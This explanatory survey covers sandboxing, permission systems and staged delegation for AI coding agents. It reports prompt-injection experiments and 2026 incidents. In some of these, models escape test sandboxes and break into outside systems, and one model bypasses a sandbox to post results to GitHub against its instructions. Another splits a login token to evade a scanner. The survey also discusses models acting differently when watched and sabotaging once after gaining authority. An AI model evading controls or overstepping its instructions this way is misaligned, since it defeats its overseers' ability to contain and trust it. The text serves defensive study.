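Ghosh (2026) points out in *Tracekit Box* that containers share a kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. A program in a virtual machine has its own kernel, so to reach the host it must also exploit a flaw in the software that runs the machine. Firecracker, which creates small virtual machines called micro-VMs, keeps that software simple so that there are fewer places for a flaw. Its machines start in a few hundred milliseconds, so each job can have a new one. gVisor, another sandboxing tool, slows programs down.

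Nobody has measured how much safety each step adds for coding agents. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation methods and permission systems on the same benchmark. In one benchmark in the review, capable models could find and exploit weaknesses deliberately placed in containers. This is a good reason to check a container's configuration, but it doesn't show how often a model would escape from a properly configured one.

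Stronger isolation also doesn't protect anything the owner gives the agent access to. A virtual machine with the live website's password and an open internet connection may protect the site less than a simple sandbox with neither.

### Permissions stored outside the conversation

Many users try to restrict agents by listing forbidden commands. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 such lists from public projects, which found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. There are usually many ways to get the same effect as a forbidden command, and whoever writes the list has to think of them all. A list of allowed actions instead blocks anything its writer forgot.

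Even a good list of allowed actions can be too broad, because the steps of a task need different permissions. Suppose one agent runs the unpacker's tests and another edits its code. An attacker has planted a file that makes the tests print an official-looking instruction to change `src/login.py`. If both agents share a policy that permits edits in `src`, the agent that runs the tests can follow the instruction. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

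*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a harness that gives each agent its own permissions. Each permission, or capability, is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of action (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a condition on the action's details, such as which folder a file is in. The harness stores each agent's capabilities where the model can't edit them. When an agent requests an action of kind e with details a, the harness carries it out only if the agent has a capability (e, φ) for which φ(a) is true.

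CapScope sets these permissions in three steps:

1. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model sees only the user's request and the names of the files, and proposes the permissions that the whole task will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the task's ceiling.
3. When the main agent delegates a step, it requests permissions for the new agent, and the harness grants only those that fall within the ceiling.

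A requested capability (e, φ′) falls within (e, φ) if it allows nothing extra:

∀a: φ′(a) → φ(a)

Permission to write anywhere in `src` can therefore shrink to permission to write `src/unpack.py`, but not the other way round. Text that an agent reads later can change what it requests, but can't raise the limit on its permissions. To apply φ to a file, the harness must work out where a path containing `..` or a symbolic link leads, so CapScope depends on the harness correctly performing the same check that the unpacker needs.

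Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope in a controlled experiment with five small Python repairs. They planted the same malicious instruction in one of five places, such as a code comment or the test output, and ran each combination of repair and place three times under each of four permission systems. All 300 runs used the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Permissions | Runs in which the planted action took effect, out of 75 | Successful repairs, out of 75 | Average time |
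|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| General list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

Under CapScope, the model still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs. The harness stopped it in all but three, without trying to recognise malicious text or make the model more sceptical. The general list of forbidden actions had almost no effect, because the planted actions were ordinary ones, such as writing to a project file.

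All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still succeed if an agent has broader permissions than its step needs, or if the planted text influences which permissions the main agent requests for other agents. Permissions can also be too narrow. In two of the seven failed repairs, the ceiling left out permission to edit the file that needed fixing. Rashidi found that none of the enforcement systems in the review addressed mistakes by the person or program that writes the policy.

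The extra time came partly from the model repeating requests that the harness had refused. Five CapScope runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average; the median was 208 seconds.

The experiment covered one model and five easy tasks, and used the same attack text against every system. An attacker who knew how CapScope worked might write more effective text. Even if we treat the 75 runs as independent, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

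CapScope also does not control what an allowed action does. Permission to run the tests includes permission to run whatever code the tests load, so Bouras and colleagues say a sandbox is still necessary. The agent with permission to write `src/unpack.py` can write anything in it, including an unpacker that accepts `..\config`.

### Controlling the ways out

A useful agent usually needs some contact with systems outside its sandbox. It may have to download a library, log in to a service and hand over its finished work. Tracekit Box, an open-source system, puts a check on each of these actions. The agent works in a micro-VM with no network card, and the VM's only connections are a few channels to a program on the host.

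That program lets the agent connect to addresses on an approved list. If the agent requests any other address, a person has up to two minutes to approve it. The program refuses addresses on the owner's internal network even if they are on the list.

The agent holds a placeholder instead of a real password or key. The program on the host substitutes the real value as a request leaves, but only if the request is going to the service that the key belongs to. If a prompt injection gets the agent to publish its key, the attacker receives only the useless placeholder. Anthropic does something similar for Claude Code sessions in the cloud. The user's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds it to requests after checking, for example, that the agent is sending its changes to the right branch.

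When the agent finishes, Tracekit Box decides whether to accept each changed file before it writes any of them to the project. Some files can make code run automatically later, such as the instructions for the project's build service, and the user must explicitly consent before the agent's version replaces them. The system also signs a record of each decision.

Ghosh ran 13 scripted checks of these barriers on real hardware, and all 13 passed. In one, a program in the micro-VM tried to fetch a page from an address not on the list. In another, it tried to send the placeholder in the wrong part of a request. Fuzzing the code that handles data from the agent or from outside servers found nine flaws, which Ghosh fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site.

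These checks cover only attacks that Ghosh thought of. He notes that nobody has yet put a capable agent in Tracekit Box and told it to get out, which would be a harder test. Tracekit Box also controls which addresses an agent contacts, but not what it sends them. A service on the approved list might fetch files from other sites on request, and an agent could use it to pass data to an attacker. Lampson's payroll program could similarly leak data through the bill, a message that the customer had to allow.

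### Working on a copy

An agent can do less damage if it works on a copy of the project and the owner merges the changes only after checking them. Programmers already do this with branches, separate lines of development that leave the main version untouched. The same approach can protect data. Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, describe a system in which agents repair the programs that process a company's data. It works as follows:

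1. The system gives the agent a copy-on-write branch, which shares the original's data and stores only what the agent changes.
2. The agent investigates the fault, edits the program and runs it on the branch.
3. A check written by the data's owner examines the result and returns true or false.
4. If the result is true, the system merges all the changes at once, so other programs never see half of them.

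Tagliabue and Greco took the idea from proof-carrying code, but their check is a test of whether the resulting tables look right for the business, not a proof. They tried the system on one simulated fault, a conflict between two versions of software libraries, and describe the trial as a demonstration of feasibility, not a benchmark. Some models failed to repair the fault, but the company's live data was not harmed.

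That last result follows from the design, which never merges a failed attempt. A wrong repair that passes the check is harder to deal with. Tagliabue and Greco say that agents can't introduce silent bugs this way any more than people can, but the check in their demonstration, like any other test, can miss errors. The owner can undo a bad merge later, though by then other programs may have used the wrong data.

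A branch also protects only what the system has copied. If the agent sends an email or leaks a password, discarding the branch doesn't reverse that, so the agent still needs limits on its network access and credentials.

Copies can also reduce approval fatigue. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. The researchers suggest staging an agent's changes so that the user can inspect and correct them together. Rashidi also describes a system that can save or restore an agent's working state in under ten milliseconds, so the time needed for copying need not be an obstacle.

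### Failures of containment in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox failure. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the models exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the sandbox allowed them to use. By Lampson's rule, that service needed to be as trustworthy as the sandbox.

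OpenAI hadn't applied the safeguards from its public products to these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, although it may have designed that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI has since added network controls meant to stop a single compromised service from giving a model internet access on its own. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by a route the network filter didn't cover.

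Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that, across six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Most of the time, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

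Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When it checked its internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources, but it did find further configuration errors that models had used. None of these had compromised outside systems. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to keep access keys outside the sandbox. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

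Before giving the agent any work, the owner of the unpacker could do a simple version of this check by running two commands inside the sandbox, one that tries to write a file outside the project folder and one that tries to contact an address that isn't on the list. The settings are wrong if either command succeeds. If both fail, the sandbox blocks at least the obvious routes.

Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how often coding agents escape from sandboxes. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and doesn't say in how many the connection was open. The models were also told to break into systems, and ran without some of the safeguards in Anthropic's products. OpenAI found after its incident that using ChatGPT's harness and standard instructions could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure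 in the same kind of test. An agent writing an unpacker has less reason to attack anything, so the rate in ordinary work may be far lower.

The true number of incidents could also be higher than the published number, because people can report only the failures they notice. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic also cautions against reading much into its newest model being the only one to stop after recognising that its target was real. The three incidents aren't a controlled comparison, because each involved a different model on a different task.

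### When the code leaves the sandbox

A sandbox around the agent doesn't protect the web server where the merged unpacker will run. Even a perfectly confined agent can write a flawed unpacker, because the sandbox lets it write code in the project folder.

The code often leaves the sandbox before release. A colleague who downloads the agent's branch and runs its tests is running the agent's code on an ordinary laptop, which may hold passwords for other systems. Ghosh's example workflow avoids this by running the agent's code in a job that holds no secrets. A separate job can change the shared repository, but it runs none of the repository's code.

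The owner can confine the finished unpacker too. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can wrap any process, and most operating systems have their own tools for this. The unpacker has to run as a separate process, because a function inside the website's main program would share all of that program's access. For each upload, the website could start the unpacker with no network connection and with permission only to read that archive and write to a new, empty folder. The operating system can also limit its memory, disk space and running time.

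This would deal with several of the owner's questions for every possible archive, without anyone having to find the flaw in the code:

- If an entry named `photos/../../config` gets past the unpacker's own check, the operating system refuses to write the file, because it applies the limit to the place where the path really leads.
- If an upload of 10 megabytes expands to 10 gigabytes, a limit of 1 gigabyte stops it a tenth of the way through.
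- If an archive would keep the unpacker busy for hours, the time limit ends the process after, say, 30 seconds.
- If the unpacker contains a backdoor that writes files wherever the sender likes, it can write only to the new folder, and it can't contact anyone.

The operating system enforces the rule that no file may escape as the program runs, so the rule doesn't need a proof, which would have required a correct definition of where each path leads. The guarantee depends on the kernel and the owner's settings, but no longer on the unpacker, the model that wrote it or the compiler that built it. An attacker can still make an upload fail, but this mostly affects the attacker's own upload.

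Confinement does not make the unpacked files correct. The unpacker could still garble a photo, or use the wrong name when an archive gives one file two names. A backdoor could alter the contents of a document. Symbolic links also remain dangerous. The unpacker may create a link in its folder that points to the website's settings file. The link is harmless while the unpacker runs, because the unpacker can't open that file. But the website can, and if it later follows the link to show the visitor an "uploaded" file, it will display its own settings. The owner would have to delete any links from the folder before the website uses it.

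## Widening an agent's authority in stages

Staged delegation means giving an agent more authority as evidence of its reliability accumulates, and taking authority back if later evidence is unfavourable. For example, the website's owner might let the agent merge small changes by itself after a few hundred good ones, while still reading every change to the unpacker. Most of the evidence is a record of past tasks, so the method depends on how well that record predicts the agent's performance on the next task.

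### A plan for one website

The owner would first sort the agent's work into classes, because a good record of correcting spelling says little about file handling. Each class has its own permissions, and its own events that move the agent back a stage:

| Class of task | Permission at first | Permission after a good record | What moves the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout of the upload page | The agent proposes, a person merges | The agent merges | An edit outside the page's own files |
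| Updates to approved libraries | The agent proposes, a person merges | The agent merges if the tests pass | A release that the owner has to undo because of an update |
| Code that decides where unpacked files go | The agent proposes, a person reads every line | The agent installs it on a test site, a person releases it | Any file written outside the folder |
| Deleting customers' files, or changing the agent's own permissions | None | None | Any attempt |

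Before the agent starts, the owner should decide what counts as a good record, such as 300 changes in a row without a fault. An owner who sets the number afterwards can find a reason to accept whatever record the agent has.

The site's owner can also release the code in stages. The site might send 1% of uploads to the new unpacker, then 10%, then all of them, and keep the old version in case it has to roll back. Suppose the site receives 10,000 uploads a day and the new version garbles one in 1,000. A full release would garble about ten files on the first day, whereas the 1% release would garble one every ten days on average. The smaller release does less damage but takes longer to reveal the fault, so a day without garbled files at 1% is weak evidence that the new version works. The owner could find the fault sooner by running the new version on copies of all the uploads and comparing its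 output with the old version's.

Rolling back a release restores the earlier program but can't undo the theft of a file. Gradual release also works poorly against an attacker, who can wait until the new version handles every upload.

### Published schemes

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and mentions the better-known levels for self-driving cars. Recent schemes for AI agents differ in what they grade.

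Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and does the work.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
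5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

They argue that developers can choose the level independently of how capable the model is. A very strong model can operate at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action. The level also doesn't determine how much harm the agent could do, because that depends on its tools.

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. To find an agent's level, testers would first give it tasks with no help, then add help until it succeeded often enough. This measures how much help an agent needs, but an agent that needs none may still need supervision, because it could leak a password while completing its tasks.

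*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) assigns each of an agent's actions to one of three tiers. The agent may take autonomous actions without review, may only propose advisory ones, and may never take prohibited ones, whatever its instructions. In the paper's example, an automated code reviewer may read changes and run analysis tools without review, may draft comments for a developer to accept, and may never merge anything or alter the build settings. The policy must also contain stop conditions, such as a deadline or a maximum number of attempts, because an agent told only to succeed may keep trying indefinitely.

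Before a team writes such a policy, Arora and colleagues would require it to justify using an agent by naming a measurable advantage over simpler software. Their own code reviewer fails this test because its task is predictable enough for an ordinary prompted model. They say little about how an action could move from the advisory to the autonomous tier as a track record grows.

Adjusting an agent's authority as its record changes is central to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026). The proposal distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is its public history, from trust, the threshold a particular user sets for a particular task. Agents with little trust work under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of each transaction, while those with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly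 or a monitor detects suspicious behaviour, an automatic "circuit breaker" cancels its permissions, including any it has passed to other agents. For high-stakes work, agents would get access only for the duration of one task, whatever their history.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates what an agent may take part in from how independently it may act. Its five levels, from lowest to highest, are observing, proposing, acting with approval, acting alone within limits, and passing some authority to other agents. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that authority should shrink as evidence decreases. It would let a coding agent write patches and propose tests, but require independent review before anyone merges a security-sensitive change.

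An agent may also find that a task needs a file outside its limits, and there has to be a rule for what happens then. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) sets out three options: forbid the change, let the agent ask a person or another agent for an extension, or let it extend the limit itself and record why. A strict limit can make a correct repair impossible, as it did in two of CapScope's failed runs. But an agent that can extend its own limits already has authority over whatever lies beyond them, so requiring it to ask for an extension suits staged delegation best.

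None of these designs comes with an experiment showing that it reduces harm. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and call empirical validation their immediate next step.

### How much a clean record supports

The jedi.be post *Trust, Accountability and AI Coding Swarms* argues that the likelihood of failure is "basically unknowable" for AI agents, so people should concentrate on limiting the impact. Limiting the impact is good advice, but the post is too pessimistic about the likelihood of failure, because an agent's record on independent tasks puts a bound on it.

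Suppose an agent fails on each task with probability p. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so the record is reasonable evidence that p is lower. The dividing line is where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A clean record of 300 tasks therefore supports a failure rate of at most about 1%, and it takes about 30,000 tasks to support 0.01%. The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but the record alone can't show that.

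The owner can then compare the bound with the cost of a failure. If delegating a task saves $50 of work and a failure costs c dollars, delegation pays on average when pc is less than 50. With p at its upper bound of 3/n, this becomes:

c < 50n/3

After 300 clean tasks, the limit on the cost of a failure is $5,000. A failure that costs $500 would cost at most about $5 per task on average, well below the $50 saved, but one that costs $50,000 could cost $500 per task. The record therefore justifies delegating only the first kind of task. Bringing the possible cost of the second down to $5 per task would take 30,000 clean tasks, or 600 working days at 50 a day. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) sets out a formal rule that more severe actions require more confidence that they are authorised. Comparing averages is not enough for a business that a single $50,000 loss would close, which needs a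 wider margin than one that could absorb the loss.

One failure in 300 tasks raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The agent would then need about 470 tasks in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1%.

The tasks also have to be independent. If the 300 tasks were 30 batches of ten nearly identical edits, an agent that got one edit in a batch right would probably get the other nine right too. The record would then count as closer to 30 tasks than 300, and the bound would be about 10%.

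Finally, the owner has to notice the failures. If people notice only half of them, a clean record of 300 tasks limits the rate of noticed failures to 1% and the rate of all failures to 2%. If people notice a share d of failures, the bound after n clean tasks is 3/(nd). For vulnerabilities that nobody has yet exploited, d may be close to zero, so even a very long clean record is almost no evidence that they are rare.

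### Failure rates too low to measure

Some software has to fail so rarely that no feasible operating record could show that it meets the requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, where a typical target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running at once.

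Butler and Finelli argue that engineers can't avoid this by combining several separately written programs, each with a failure rate that testing can measure. Calculating the combined failure rate this way assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment had cast doubt on that assumption, and testing it at such low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

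Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a clean record predicts. For someone with no other evidence, they found, a period without failure gives only about an even chance of another period of the same length without one. The calculation is short for tasks. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that n clean tasks will be followed by n more is:

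(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

For 300 tasks, this is 50.1%. Other evidence, such as a proof or a simple design, can justify more confidence than the record does. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify the confidence sought for the most critical systems.

Rare triggers cause the same difficulty. If a fault appears only on an input that the program meets once in a billion runs, the chance of seeing it in a million runs is:

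1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

The program would have a clean record 99.9% of the time even with the fault. If the input turned up at random, this would hardly matter, because a $50,000 failure once in a billion runs costs an average of five thousandths of a cent per run. But the backdoor in the unpacker depends on a string in the archive's comment, and the person who planted it can send that string whenever they like and needs to do so only once. The record measures only how often ordinary visitors trigger the fault.

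### When the record stops applying

A new version of the model may behave differently from the version that produced the track record. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, a change to the model, its prompts, its tools or its environment invalidates the certificate, although a minor update could go through a faster review. Arora and colleagues require a team to repeat its tests of the tier boundaries after every model upgrade, and not to rely on accuracy scores alone. If the developer replaces the model every three months, an owner with 50 tasks per working day collects about 3,200 results for each version, which is enough to support a failure rate of about 0.1% but not 0.01%.

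The owner could shorten the wait by testing the new version on old tasks in a sandbox. The agent's developer can also pool results from many customers, and may gather 30,000 tasks within a day. But most of those results come from systems other than the owner's website, and the developer may never hear about a failure that appears a month later.

An agent's record also stops applying when its tasks get harder. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The same thing can happen without the agent intending it if the owner starts with easy work, as most people would. Suppose 290 of the agent's 300 clean tasks were corrections to text and ten were changes to file handling. Those ten tasks support only the conclusion that the failure rate for file handling is at most about 26%.

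While a person reviews every change, the agent's record reflects the reviewer's work as well as its own, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform with less supervision. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 4% of its tasks and the reviewer catches nine in ten of them, a serious mistake reaches release in only 0.4% of tasks, compared with 4% without the reviewer. The owner should therefore count every serious mistake the reviewer catches as a failure by the agent, even though it did no harm.

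Supervision might also affect the agent's behaviour. Some models recognise tests, and a model that behaves well because someone is watching may behave worse after a promotion that removes the supervision. The owner can respond by closely auditing a random sample of tasks, chosen only after the agent has finished its work so that it can't know which ones to expect. If the owner audits 300 of 3,000 tasks and finds no faults, the 1% bound applies to all 3,000, as long as the audits would have revealed any faults.

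Audits are much better at catching repeated sabotage than a single act. If reviewers audit one task in ten, an agent that sabotages 30 tasks has a 96% chance of being caught, while one that sabotages a single task has a 10% chance. The most harmful plan for a hostile agent would be to work honestly until it had the authority it wanted and then act once.

No record can rule this out, so the owner also needs limits that don't depend on one. Tomašev and colleagues would control irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email, more strictly than reversible ones, such as drafting a message. Such controls may seldom interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of about a million sampled actions by agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would need permission for eight.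 But Claude classified the actions, seeing each one in isolation. Merging a flawed unpacker would count as reversible because the owner can undo the merge, even though a visitor may have stolen a file in the meantime.

### How people extend authority in practice

Anthropic's study also contains some of the best field data on how people widen an agent's authority, covering Claude Code sessions and requests through its API from late 2025 to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. This increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities.

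More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but the data also fit other explanations. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow or doing too much. The sample included only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user who might have worked this way from the start.

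The data do not show that users based these extensions on a measured failure rate. Many users extended authority in one step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules such as "allow anything run by Python", which have practically the same effect because a Python script can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

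### Letting a model approve the actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks some of the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder, since the user can undo those. The second model, a classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually.

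Anthropic also released auto mode in stages. It began as a research preview on one subscription plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the individual and team plans, while large companies could still choose whether to turn it on.

The company justified the change with a controlled experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, since they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, but the difference is still very large.

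Adding the human check to the automatic one would have helped little. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. As with the paired reviewers discussed earlier, the second check was weakest on the cases the first had missed.

How often auto mode misses a dangerous action depends heavily on which actions people test it on:

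| Test | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks in an outside stress test | 81% |

With only 52 real cases, the true rate for such actions could be between roughly 9% and 30%. The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account of a test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. The test used an older Claude model, and a language model did most of the grading. BestHub says the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were built to probe the boundary. An owner who gives vague instructions may see results closer to the last row than to the first.

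Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. The rule of three puts the success rate at no more than about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent. If the ten repeats of a scenario nearly always give the same result, there are effectively only 72 tests and the bound is about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, and an attacker who tuned them against the new ones might do better.

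Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what. All these figures except those from the stress test come from Anthropic or work it commissioned. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

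### Authority withdrawn and restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that went back a stage. The company had given some staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Its earlier evaluations had not shown how the model would behave when it met an obstacle. Earlier models tended to give up, but this one kept looking for a way round.

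In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The project's public instructions were to submit results to its GitHub repository, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and submitted its results to GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them as the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. Each step could look harmless by itself, which is a problem for any scheme that grants permission one action at a time.

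OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier actions because its behaviour varies by chance. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

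The replay missed some actions, all of which OpenAI judged low severity. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it could on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. A record kept for staged delegation should count a near miss like this as a failure, because the agent chose to run the command and only luck stopped it from working.

A few weeks without problems in one setting are also little evidence of how an agent will behave in another. The hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in took place in the same month as OpenAI's report.

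Amazon's response to a series of outages in March 2026 is harder to assess, because the company disputes what happened. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says the worst outage blocked checkout and account access on Amazon's shopping site for six hours. Rogelberg (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon held a mandatory meeting to examine the outages. According to The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off every AI-assisted change. A briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. However, Fortune (2026) reports that someone deleted a reference to AI from the meeting document before the meeting took place.

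Amazon told Fortune that the meeting was a routine weekly review and denied introducing new approval requirements. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code.

If the reported rule existed, it withdrew authority based on the engineer's seniority, regardless of the agent's record or the type of task. A one-line change to a help page would need the same sign-off as a change to the checkout. Senior engineers would also have to review far more code, which makes approval fatigue likely.

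Amazon says the one incident that involved AI began when an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Most published schemes place giving advice at or near the bottom of the scale of authority, where the agent can't change anything itself, but in this case the engineer made the change with an engineer's permissions.

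## Combining the evidence into one argument

Grading an agent only by its permissions would miss the risk in Amazon's incident, where the agent only gave advice. Aviation's rules for software tools instead depend on whether anyone checks a tool's output and how much harm an error could do. The website's owner could use this approach, along with the assurance case and the trust profile, to decide how much evidence the unpacker needs.

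### Check the output or qualify the tool

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and its companion DO-330 covers the tools for building and checking that software. Each project must meet a list of objectives, such as showing that the source code follows the project's coding rules. If a tool does some of this work and nobody verifies its output, the project must qualify the tool. This means showing that the tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*).

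A project doesn't have to qualify a tool if it independently verifies the tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group with no official authority, gives the compiler as an example. Aerospace projects typically don't qualify their compilers because they test the compiled program. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) is stricter and says compilers for safety-critical code should be qualified. Testing the compiled program would probably catch a compiler's ordinary mistakes, but not a backdoor like Thompson's.

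The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool does and on the software's level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists the combinations. A tool whose output becomes part of the software can insert an error, so it needs tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) for level A software and TQL-4 for level D. A tool that only checks the software can at worst miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5, the lowest level. If the project also uses the tool's result to justify dropping another check, the tool needs TQL-4 for level A and B software. Qualification requires meeting 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5.

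Under these rules, a coding agent that writes level A software needs no qualification if people verify everything it produces, and needs TQL-1 if they verify nothing. A model that only reviews the code needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its approval replaces other tests.

A language model seems unlikely to be able to meet TQL-1. Pothon explains that the developer of an ordinary code generator writes down every rule the tool uses to translate its input into source code, then checks the rules and tests that the tool follows them. A language model has no such list of rules. Testers of a code generator can also use one input to represent a class of equivalent inputs. But nobody knows which English requests are equivalent for a language model, and it may even give different answers to the same request. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, tools used to build a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need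 qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, these tools could include the software that trained it.

Any qualification would also soon be out of date, because a project can reuse it without further work only for the same version of the tool, in the same environment and for the same purpose. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* calls requalification lengthy and expensive, and suggests adapting the standards, for example by requiring developers to monitor a model's confidence as it generates code.

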